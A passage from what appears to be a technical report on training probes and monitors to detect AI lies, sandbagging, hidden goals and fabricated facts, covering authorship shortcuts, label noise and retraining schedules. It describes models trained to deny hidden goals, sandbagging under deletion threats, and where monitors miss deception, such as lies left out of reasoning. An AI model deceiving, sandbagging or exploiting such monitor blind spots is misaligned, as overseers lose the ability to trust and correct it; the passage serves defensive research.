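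These results are compatible with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who monitored the model that wrote the responses. A small model may not represent a larger model's wrong answer as false, so its activations need not resemble those for a lie. Size may also matter for other reasons, since every type of probe in the SHADE-Arena tests did far worse on the smallest model in each family. Nobody has yet shown whether the varied training set in *Telling FIBS* would prevent probes on small models from failing when they are tested on a different dataset.

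### Which behaviours the words reveal

Borrowed examples are safest when their labels remain correct whichever model reads them.

| Behaviour | What settles the label | Does the label hold for another model? |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help in a dangerous situation | The user's message | Yes |
| An agent misreports what a tool returned | The tool's output and the agent's report | Yes, if the model can understand both |
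| A model denies knowing an answer | What that model says under neutral conditions | Only if the other model also knows the answer |
| A model denies having a hidden goal | How developers trained that model | No |

Individual words often indicate that a request is high-stakes. On McKenzie and colleagues' training data, a classifier that only counted words was right 88.9% of the time. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes. The probe had learned more than this, since it did much better than a word-based classifier on the six test datasets. But it still sometimes relied on single words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency".

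Recognising a false report about a tool's output requires comparing it with the rest of the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such a report a contextual falsehood, and nearly all their training examples either are contextual falsehoods or contradict well-known facts. Examples that contradict well-known facts carry a small risk of being mislabelled. One set of transcripts uses common misconceptions, such as the belief that sleeping with an electric fan on is deadly. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B 40 of the questions, it answered 33 correctly, five incorrectly and two unclearly. If it believes its wrong answers, a borrowed transcript that gives the same answer contains an error rather than a lie, so the label is wrong for that model.

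When the label depends on a particular model's beliefs, a developer has to establish those beliefs first. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that Liars' Bench left Mistral and Qwen out of one setting because the models did not describe themselves consistently under neutral conditions. Without a consistent description, there was nothing to compare a possible lie with.

A probe trained on contextual falsehoods might still detect such lies if the model represents both kinds of falsehood similarly. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the models did not have. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. UK AISI, which had built seven of the models, had earlier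 found probes ineffective on them.

One of the eight models shows why the wording of a denial is not enough to tell whether it is false. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers at a 2% false positive rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The model may have had no goal of steering free users towards Bird Labs, in which case its denials to them were true.

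These results are less impressive because a simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. This self-report needed no training and had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The test also included only lies that a monitor had flagged after reading the model's reasoning, which the probe did not see. Lies that leave no trace in the reasoning may be harder to detect.

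The probes did even better on false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But another language model labelled those answers by reading them. Since a model with different training could recognise the falsehoods from the text, a text monitor from another developer might have caught them too.

### When authorship predicts the label

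Suppose a developer trains a probe on 1,000 transcripts of sabotage by another model and 1,000 ordinary transcripts from the monitored model. The probe can classify every transcript correctly by recognising which model wrote it, without learning anything about sabotage.

In use, the monitored model writes everything, so this probe would flag nothing. Its false positive rate would be zero, which might reassure the developer, but its recall would also be zero. Testing on held-out data from the same set would not reveal the problem, because authorship would predict the label there as well. If the bad examples were the model's own and the good ones were borrowed, the probe would flag everything, and the failure would at least be easy to notice.

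A probe can easily distinguish a model's own text from human text. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four small models summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. They averaged each model's activations over the text and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the model's summaries from human ones. AUROC was at least 0.998 when the model read both the prompt and the summary, and at least 0.985 when it read only the summary. Perplexity did almost as well with the prompt, but no better than chance without it. The activations therefore contained signs of authorship beyond how surprising the words were.

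An earlier study, *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), found such a signal as a direction in the model's activations, and used it to make the model claim or deny having written a text, regardless of who wrote it.

The remedy is to include the same ratio of good to bad examples from each writer. The table shows an invented training set that does this.

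| Writer | Misbehaviour | Ordinary behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 1,000 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts |
| The monitored model | 100 transcripts | 100 transcripts |

The rows do not need to be the same size. Let *B* and *G* be the numbers of bad and good examples. If misbehaviour looks the same whoever wrote the text, a well-fitted probe will add the following amount to the log-odds of misbehaviour when the text is borrowed:

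ln(*B* / *G*) for borrowed text − ln(*B* / *G*) for own text.

In the table, both ratios are 1, so the difference is zero and authorship does not help the probe. If the developer had used all 1,000 of the model's ordinary transcripts but still only 100 bad ones, the difference would be ln 10, or 2.3. The probe would then give borrowed text ten times higher odds of being bad than the model's own text with the same content.

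The hardest cell to fill is misbehaviour by the monitored model. If it stays empty, adding borrowed examples of good behaviour does not fully solve the problem, because all the training text from the monitored model is still good. The second ratio is zero, the formula gives infinity, and training pushes the scores of the model's own text as low as it can. It is safer to leave out the whole second row and take both classes from the other writer. The developer can then use the monitored model's ordinary responses to set the threshold, without training on them.

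Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to prevent a probe from using the origin of the text as a shortcut. Some of their transcripts come from games in which language models lie to one another. The researchers also had the same models produce statements under an added instruction to lie or tell the truth, then deleted the instruction. Counts for two of the games show that the balance was uneven.

| Game | Added instruction | False statements | Truthful statements |
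|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us | Yes | 1,616 | 1,303 |
| Among Us | No | 1,616 | 1,929 |
| Werewolf | Yes | 1,673 | 0 |
| Werewolf | No | 1,673 | 3,346 |

In Among Us, a rule that labels a statement false whenever the model had an added instruction would be right 55% of the time, little better than chance. In Werewolf, the same rule would be right 75% of the time, because every statement made under an instruction is false. Werewolf makes up only 4% of the dataset, so this shortcut can have only a limited effect on a probe trained on all of it. The shortcut would be a greater concern for a probe trained on Werewolf alone.

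Cells in equal proportions can still differ in other ways. If the borrowed sabotage is about software and the borrowed ordinary transcripts are about cooking, the probe can learn to detect the topic instead of the sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for transcript length and the number of messages.

A developer can check a finished probe for the authorship shortcut using only transcripts of good behaviour, some borrowed and some written by the monitored model. The developer calculates how often a random borrowed transcript scores higher on the probe than a random one from the model. If the two sets are otherwise similar, the result should be close to 0.5. A result of 0.95 would mean that the probe gives higher misbehaviour scores for unfamiliar authorship, or for something closely related to it.

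The shortcut comes from a flaw in how the training set is arranged, so borrowed text can still work well if both classes come from the same source. Obeso and colleagues' probes for fabricated names and dates lost little accuracy when trained on answers from a different model, which had written both the correct and the incorrect claims.

### Whether models notice borrowed text

Some models can report that a reply in their context is not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only questions that it answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text supporting or opposing the model's usual choice into its side of the conversation, and asked it whether all of its earlier text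 was its own.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the opposing insertions, depending on where in the conversation they appeared, and none of its own unaltered text. It flagged many more insertions when it could reason before answering or was given a fuller description of how insertion works. Some other models almost never flagged an insertion.

Style was a major cue for the Claude models. When another model had rephrased the inserted text, the odds that Opus 4.5 flagged it were 4.7 times higher. For example, if Opus 4.5 flagged 10% of insertions in its own style, it would flag about 34% of rephrased ones. The odds were 23 times higher for Claude Haiku 4.5, but rephrasing made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to whether the text opposed its usual preference.

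In longer transcripts of agents at work, the models also used cues that had little to do with authorship. Testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages by GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason to think the messages were not its own. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim an attempt at a software task as their own if it had succeeded. A training set could contain similar cues if, for instance, all the borrowed sabotage had passed through one program and all the ordinary transcripts through another.

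Wang and colleagues studied models' written output and tested no monitors, so applying their findings to monitors is an inference. It is reasonable because a model's output can only identify a text as foreign if its activations carry some sign of this, and a probe could use the same sign. But a model's failure to mention foreign text is poor evidence that a probe will be unaffected by authorship. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue altered conversations, the output almost never mentioned the alteration. Ardoin and colleagues' classifiers could identify the writer almost perfectly from the activations of models with no more than about 8 billion parameters.

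Inserted text can also make labels wrong. When text opposing Opus 4.5's usual choice was inserted at the start of its reasoning, the model moved back towards that choice in 49% of cases, often without saying that anything was wrong. If a developer inserts the beginning of a deceptive answer and lets the model finish it, the model may similarly correct the deception. Labelling the whole response as deceptive would then teach the monitor to flag an honest correction, so someone has to check the part that the model wrote.

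## Training on the model's own output

When the monitored model writes the training text, the monitor learns from the same model it will later check, but the training text can still differ from the text it will check in other ways. If the misbehaviour is rare, the developer has to put the model under pressure to get examples, and lies told under pressure may differ from those the model tells in use. Lies are also harder to label than factual errors such as wrong dates, because the label depends on what the model believes.

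### Collecting and splitting the text

The developer should sample responses using the system prompt, tools and sampling settings the model will have when deployed, and prompts that call for the same kind of answer. To train probes for long factual answers, Obeso and colleagues took an existing set of 2,280 prompts and added about ten times as many, on academic topics, famous people, citations and court cases. They also asked the model for as many names, dates and numbers as possible. This pushes the model to give details it may not know, without asking it to make errors.

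Getting a model to lie usually takes more pressure, and some scenarios produce far more lies than others. Hopkins and colleagues found that scenarios designed to make models hide an ability or underperform produced lies more than 76% of the time in every model they tested. Scenarios that encouraged models to agree with a user's mistake stayed below about 32%. A developer who kept every lie could end up with a training set of mostly lies about ability, so it is better to limit how many come from each scenario.

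If pressuring the model yields only a few bad examples, the developer should still keep plenty of good ones. In *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes on spam and honesty tasks. With one to ten positive examples, training on many negative examples worked better on average than training on a balanced set.

The positive and negative training examples should both come from the monitored model. Otherwise, the monitor may learn to recognize which model wrote the text instead of the behavior it is meant to detect. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this problem in sandbagging detectors in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detectors' recall was 89% when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when all the text came from one model.

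Finally, the developer should hold out whole kinds of misbehaviour for testing. A random split puts every kind of lie in both the training set and the test set, so the score measures only how well the monitor recognises familiar kinds. The number of held-out kinds limits what the test can show, however many examples each contains. Suppose a monitor fails on one kind of lie in five. A test on six randomly chosen kinds would miss all of its failures about 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and a test on ten kinds about 11%.

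### Errors that a source can settle

Training on the model's own output works fairly well for detecting fabricated facts. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, each on 2,000 long answers by the model it would monitor. The probes' AUROC on new answers was between 0.87 and 0.90. These probes included low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. The adapters made the probes more accurate than plain linear ones, but they can change what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

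The labels mark whole phrases, while the error may sit in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The researchers therefore started with token labels and gradually shifted to training on the highest score in each phrase,

*p*(phrase) = max *p*ᵢ, over all tokens *i* in the phrase.

One high-scoring token is enough to flag a wrong phrase, but every token in a correct phrase has to score low.

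Checking claims against sources still leaves some doubtful labels. The language model that did the labelling could mark a claim as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and the researchers counted the last two as errors. A true but obscure claim could therefore be labelled an error, which might teach a probe to flag obscurity. The method is also less suited to errors that don't involve a fabricated name, such as an answer that links two real people who never met.

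The probes transferred well to new topics. Llama-3.3-70B's probe, trained on the pooled answers of five models, had an AUROC of 0.90 on general factual questions, 0.91 on medical questions and 0.88 on mathematics problems, although its training set included no medical questions or mathematics problems. Mathematics solutions contain few names or dates to fabricate, so the probe had probably learned a more general sign of error.

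Mistral's probe did about as well when trained on answers Mistral did not write, so training on the model's own output was not essential for this task. Lies, however, depend more on the model that produces them.

### Lies of a kind the monitor has not seen

Hopkins and colleagues wanted to know whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on lies the monitored models hadn't produced themselves. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, checking each model's answers against beliefs it had stated under neutral conditions. The table describes four of the main kinds of lie.

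| Kind of lie | Pressure on the model | What counted as a candidate lie |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | It plays a family's spokesperson while a user asks about a relative's criminal record | It denies a fact that it states correctly under neutral conditions |
| Sandbagging | The prompt threatens to delete it if its chess rating goes above 1,200 | It chooses a worse move than it does without the threat |
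| Unfaithful reasoning | Earlier examples teach it that a star marks the right answer, then the star appears next to a wrong one | It picks the starred answer and gives a reason that leaves out the star |
| Sycophancy | The user states a mistaken opinion | It agrees, against its own earlier answer |

Other settings included role-play and debates in which the system prompt told the model to lie. The researchers also asked models "Are you sure?" to see whether they would keep their false answers.

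The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer the question "Did you lie?" with a single token. Each training set had about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. They trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on both those types and the remaining ones.

| Monitor | Lies in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 before fine-tuning | Types chosen for training | 0.60 |
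| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | Types seen in training | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3 after fine-tuning | Unseen types | 0.70–0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B with a prompt only | Its own lies | 0.98–0.99 |

On unseen types, the fine-tuned detector barely beat the same model with a prompt alone. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. A large model can do very well without any training on labelled lies, as Qwen did, but the two models' scores are not directly comparable because each model judged its own answers. Qwen's scores left so little room for improvement that fine-tuning experiments on it were inconclusive.

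How well a detector transferred between two settings depended on how similar they looked. A detector trained on false claims of inability in tasks with text characters also caught deliberate mistakes at chess. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and training on other kinds of lies almost never helped detectors catch sandbagging.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

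- **The model may not know why it gave an answer.** The process that picks the starred option may not pass any information to the process that writes the explanation. The label then refers to something the model cannot report. Models did better when the prompt presented the transcript as another AI's, which fits this explanation.
- **Some of the lies may be reflexes.** A model with little confidence in its answer may adopt the user's view without any plan to mislead. In one setting, which tested whether models favoured text presented as their own, 46% of the labels proved unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them.
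- **The pressure may change what the model believes.** A model that plays a company spokesperson may hold the spokesperson's beliefs for the length of the conversation. Its neutral answer is then a poor guide, and the detector learns to notice the change of context.

In all three cases, a detector could score well on familiar settings by learning what each setting looks like. For example, it could flag agreement in the sycophancy setting and claims of inability in the sandbagging setting.

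The study does not establish whether own output is better or worse than borrowed text, because Hopkins and colleagues report no matched run with borrowed lies. They added some off-policy data from existing deception datasets to see whether variety would help, but they report no separate result for it. In the train-and-test matrix, they filled only the row for own output. To fill the other row, a researcher could have another model answer the same prompts, train a second detector on an equal number of those answers, and test both detectors on Gemma's unseen lies. If the second detector scored 0.60, own output would have a clear advantage despite its poor transfer, but if it scored 0.75, the extra work of collecting own output would have gained nothing on new kinds of lie.

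### Instructed, spontaneous and trained-in lies

Instructed lies can differ from spontaneous ones even when the same model writes both. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, while others gave it an incentive to deceive and left the choice to the model. Luikham trained a probe on each kind of prompt and tested each probe on both kinds.

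| Training lies | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies worked on both spontaneous and instructed lies, while those trained on instructed lies lost accuracy on spontaneous ones. The loss was much larger when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for probes trained on spontaneous lies.

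Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them can also find the more obvious signs of an instructed lie. Alternatively, the noisier labels for spontaneous lies may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the setting. The experiment covers one model, and GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios. The "spontaneous" lies were also elicited, because each prompt contained a reason to deceive. Lies told when the prompt gives no such reason might be even harder to detect.

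A model can also learn a lie in training, with nothing in the prompt to reveal it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared such lies with prompted ones in *Did you lie?*, the UK AISI study mentioned earlier. For the prompted lies, they gave models trivia questions with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

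For the trained-in lies, the researchers built 13 models with hidden behaviours, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They first described a behaviour in a system prompt, such as knowing that the user is female but denying it. They collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, then fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses without the system prompt. To check whether the models had learned the belief, they gave them tasks that depended on it indirectly. For example, when a user asked one model to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. In these tests, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the trained belief about gender 78% of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 models 60% of the time.

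The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest responses that the detector does not flag. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Training text | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the type used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Borrowed true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | The model's own answers, with lies told on instruction | 0.81 | 0.65 |
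| Classifier using the probabilities of yes and no answers to unrelated questions | The model's own answers, with lies told on instruction | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language model that reads the chain of thought | None | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

All four detectors were more accurate on prompted lies when the model was more capable. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Greater capability did not help the activation and probability detectors much with trained-in lies.

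The "Did you lie?" probe, which was trained on the model's own answers, and the probe trained on borrowed statements both had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained-in lies, so they ranked responses about equally well. The "Did you lie?" probe lost less accuracy largely because of where the two probes' thresholds fell. The third detector also learned from the model's own answers, and its AUROC was only 0.62. The methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training text, but these results give no sign that training on the model's own output solves the problem.

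Thresholds also affect one of the results for borrowed text. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe set its threshold using individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, recall on role-play fell from 96% to 73%.

To find out whether training or the behaviour itself caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues also tested a standard Qwen model with the gender instructions in its system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted denials, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the trained models. The other two trained detectors were close to chance even on the prompted version, because a secret about the user's gender was too different from the lies in their training sets.

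The chain-of-thought judge had an advantage in this test because it reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The judge would find it harder to catch a model that lied without writing down its reasons. The hidden behaviours also began as system prompts, so the trained models may resemble prompted models more than a model that learned to deceive in another way would.

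### Transfer across kinds of deception

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) found that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings and did especially badly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) estimated how much better a detector could do with suitable training text. They tested probes for Mistral-Small-24B on four of the settings. After each response they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" with the answer "No", and the probes read the activations at the end of that answer. They trained one probe on existing datasets of other lies and another on half of the examples in the setting under test.

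| What the model lies about | AUROC after training on other lies | AUROC after training on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, after an instruction to convince the user | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Again, the activations contained information that a probe trained on other lies had not learned to use. In the last setting, the probe ranked honest responses above lies almost every time. Probes that read the response itself did better on the identity lies, with an AUROC of up to 0.84, but their rankings were just as badly reversed in the last setting.

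This comparison changes both the writer and the kind of lie, so it cannot show which matters more. Results from Hopkins and colleagues help separate the two, because their detector was trained on the monitored model's own output and still transferred poorly to new kinds of lie. More examples of the same kinds may not help much either. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* trained detectors on data from Liars' Bench, using 100 to 3,000 responses per model, and found only modest gains from additional data.

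Other studies have found more in common between lies. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had a perfect AUROC on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the prompts for lies. Transfer between model families gave mixed results under the same control. A new language is also a much smaller change than a new reason for lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the probe designed for a type was among the three best at detecting it for only eight of the types. Many probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so some of what they learned was common to several types.

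Developers should therefore label examples of more kinds of misbehaviour before collecting thousands of examples of one kind. This leaves fewer kinds missing from the monitor's training data, but it may not produce a general lie detector, since Hopkins and colleagues found that combining settings did not improve transfer.

### Doubtful labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model can produce the same words by reflex, while playing a role, or because its belief has changed, as Hopkins and colleagues later found in their own data.

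One case comes from an early version of a Liars' Bench setting. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A developer comparing answers would label this a lie, but a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal what it was doing.

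In another case, a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its belief about its own identity. The results were different with role-play prompts from MASK, the benchmark that also supplied Hopkins and colleagues' factual and role-play scenarios. When the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again, and it often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. A developer can use similar follow-up questions to find scenarios that a model treats as fiction, although the model's answers are weak evidence of what it believed earlier.

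Developers can get better evidence by changing one part of the scenario at a time. If a model hides a mistake from its manager, the developer can rerun the scenario with a manager who already knows about the mistake. A model that lied to keep the manager from finding out no longer has a reason to lie, but a model that denies mistakes by reflex may still deny this one.

A developer can also label an output as a lie when the model's reasoning includes a plan to deceive. But if the developer counts only these cases as lies, they will label any deception that the model leaves out of its reasoning as "honest". The monitor may then learn to detect written plans rather than deception itself, and a test that uses the same labelling rule would not reveal the problem.

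Some models are also unreliable when asked about themselves. Cooney and colleagues put 40 questions to Llama-3.3-70B about each of four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It falsely reported having the behaviour on 18% to 20% of the questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Doubtful labels limit how well a detector can score. Let *a* be the share of responses labelled as lies that are really honest, and *b* the share labelled honest that are really lies. A perfect detector gives all real lies one score and all honest responses a lower one. When we compare a response from each labelled group, mistakes in the labels produce ties and reversals, and the detector's measured AUROC is

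1 − (*a* + *b*)/2.

Cooney and colleagues checked the hazardous multiple-choice questions in Liars' Bench by asking another model whether it agreed with the answer marked as correct. That model disagreed in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. The true effect is uncertain because a model can contradict its own belief even when the answer key is wrong.

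The same formula gives reason to doubt high scores. About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and the revised labels were still imperfect. In samples of ten or fewer examples per category, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator between 60% and 100% of the time. If 10% of the final labels in each class were wrong, a perfect lie detector would score 0.90. A detector that scored 0.95 would have to predict some of the labelling mistakes, which it could do by learning the features of each setting that caused the judge to mislabel examples.

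## Mixing sources, relabelling and retraining as the model changes

Few developers have enough labelled misbehaviour from the monitored model to train a monitor on that alone. They can start with reference or borrowed text and add the model's own output as they collect it. Two older methods, scheduled sampling and DAgger, do something similar for programs that learn to write or act, and developers can use parts of both to train a monitor. The mix also has to change as developers update the model.

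### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced scheduled sampling to reduce exposure bias in generators. For each token of a reference text, the training program does the following:

1. It has the generator predict the reference token from the prefix so far, and records the loss.
2. It adds the reference token to the prefix with probability ε. Otherwise, it adds a token that the generator predicts.
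3. It moves on to the next reference token.

An untrained generator writes almost random tokens, so ε starts near 1 and falls as training continues. One schedule is

ε = *k* / (*k* + e^(*i*/*k*)),

where *i* counts the training batches so far and *k* sets how slowly ε falls.

On image captions, the method raised CIDEr, a standard quality score, from 89.5 to 92.1. Using only the generator's own tokens throughout training cut the score to 49.7. Replacing tokens with random ones gave 90.9, so part of the gain came from training on damaged prefixes of any kind. Later versions also brought small gains. *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, 2023) replaced more tokens in sentences the generator already predicted well, which improved translations by 0.5 to 0.9 points of BLEU, another automatic score.

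The method has a flaw in its target, as Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*. Suppose half the training texts are "New York" and half are "Los Angeles". If the program replaces "New" with "Los", the next reference token is still "York", so the generator learns to write "York" after "Los". Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the first and second words, and let P be their probabilities in the reference text. Even if the generator chooses first words perfectly, the prediction with the lowest loss after a first word *z* is

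ε P(*x*₂ | *x*₁ = *z*) + (1 − ε) P(*x*₂).

With ε = 0.5, the generator would follow "Los" with "York" a quarter of the time. With ε = 0, it would ignore the first word completely. More training data would not help, because the generator would be learning the wrong target more accurately. Huszár suspects that the method worked in practice because training stopped before the generator reached this solution.

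### Fresh labels for mixed text

A monitor avoids this problem if someone relabels every mixed text. The generator needs a correct next token, which nobody wrote for the altered prefix, but a monitor needs only a judgment of existing text, which an annotator can give whoever wrote it. With fresh labels, the best prediction for any prefix is the true chance of an error there. The mix of sources affects which prefixes the monitor learns most about, but not the correct prediction for any of them.

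If the developer keeps the labels from the reference text, Huszár's objection applies to the monitor too. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and four loose pens, sells half of them, then gives away five. In the mixed solution below, the model wrote steps 2 and 3. The fresh labels count a step as an error if it does not follow from the problem and the steps before it.

| Step | Reference solution | Mixed solution | Old label | Fresh label |
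|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36 | 3 × 12 = 36 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | 36 + 4 = 40 | 36 + 4 = 42 | Correct | Error |
| 3 | 40 ÷ 2 = 20 | 42 ÷ 2 = 21 | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 | Correct | Error |

With the old labels, the monitor would learn to accept 36 + 4 = 42, the kind of mistake it should catch. Step 4 needs a new label even though it comes from the reference solution, because the step before it now gives 21. If a developer instead labelled each step by comparing its result with the true one, step 3 would be an error and step 4 would be correct, but two of the four old labels would still be wrong.

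Step 4 also contradicts step 3, which might not happen in the model's own solution, so a monitor could learn to detect where the writer changes. Taking the first few steps from the reference and having the model write the rest is safer because the writer changes only once. A gradual schedule is unnecessary, since the monitored model can already write well. The main reason to keep reference text in the mix is that its labels take little work to produce.

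### DAgger, and a version for monitors

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, avoids the wrong target by asking an expert what to do in each new situation. Ross and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Record an expert doing the task, and train a first learner to copy the expert's decisions.
2. Let the learner do the task, and record the situations it reaches. The expert can take over some of the time in early rounds, when the learner might otherwise get into situations that a better learner would never reach.
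3. Have the expert give the right decision for each recorded situation.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new learner on the whole collection.
5. Repeat, then keep the learner that does best on validation data.

Under suitable conditions, this keeps the total error from growing with the square of the task's length. Because each learner trains on everything collected so far, it also has to do well in situations that earlier learners reached.

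A DAgger learner's decisions determine which situations come next, so every new learner has to do the task again. A monitor that only observes doesn't affect what the model writes next, so if the model stays the same, a single large random sample of its output already has the right mix of text. Later rounds of labelling are still useful because a better monitor is better at finding outputs worth labelling. They become necessary when the developer updates the model or when the system uses the monitor's verdicts to change the output.

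The adapted procedure has six steps:

1. Train a first monitor on reference or borrowed text, taking both classes from each writer so that authorship does not reveal the label.
2. Run the current model under the conditions of use, saving the exact tokens and the monitor's scores.
3. Choose outputs for labelling from among the flagged ones, the uncertain ones and a random sample of the rest.
4. Have annotators label these outputs without seeing the scores, which might influence them.
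5. Set aside some of the labels for testing, and train a new monitor on the remaining labels together with the earlier data.
6. Set the threshold on recent ordinary output, test the monitor on the labels set aside, and return to step 2 when the model changes.

If old examples stay in the collection, the developer has to run the saved text through the updated model to get new activations for a probe, and recheck any labels that depend on what the model believes.

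### Which outputs to label

If the only new labels came from flagged outputs, which reviewers read anyway, recall would look too high and the next monitor would have no examples of the errors that this one missed. If the developer also treated all unflagged outputs as correct, the next monitor would learn to miss the same errors.

The table shows an invented alternative in which a developer labels 850 of 10,000 responses, choosing a different share from each range of scores. Dividing the number of errors found in a range by the share labelled gives an estimate of the total errors in that range.

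| Monitor score | Responses | Labelled | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Just below the threshold | 800 | 200 | 5 | 20 |
| Low | 9,000 | 450 | 1 | 20 |

The monitor caught 40 of an estimated 80 errors, so its recall is about 50%. The estimate is rough because 20 of those 80 errors are extrapolated from a single low-scoring error in the sample. A 95% confidence interval for the low range runs from about one error to 111, which puts recall between 23% and 66%, even if the estimate for the middle range is exact. Still, the developer has learned that the monitor misses many errors and has six of them to study, which would not have been possible with labels from flagged outputs alone.

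Outputs that a monitor is unsure how to classify can be especially useful to label for training. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, tested this on a checker for steps in mathematical reasoning. The checker had several small classifiers on top of one shared model. The researchers labelled a solution only if these classifiers disagreed or had low confidence about a step, considering steps only up to the first predicted error. With a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method matched the F1 of training on the whole pool with half the labels. Training on the same number of randomly chosen solutions gave an F1 3.3 percentage points lower.

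The labels in that study came from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, so the selection rule saved computation rather than people's time. The same rule could save human labour, but if all the classifiers confidently accept an error, nobody will label it. A developer who selects uncertain outputs therefore still needs the random sample.

The number of labels needed also depends on the monitored model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and one million labels each. They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, which starts at 0.5 and falls towards a floor *F* that is lower for larger models. With *D* labels, the error is approximately

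*F* + (0.5 − *F*) × *D*₀ / (*D* + *D*₀),

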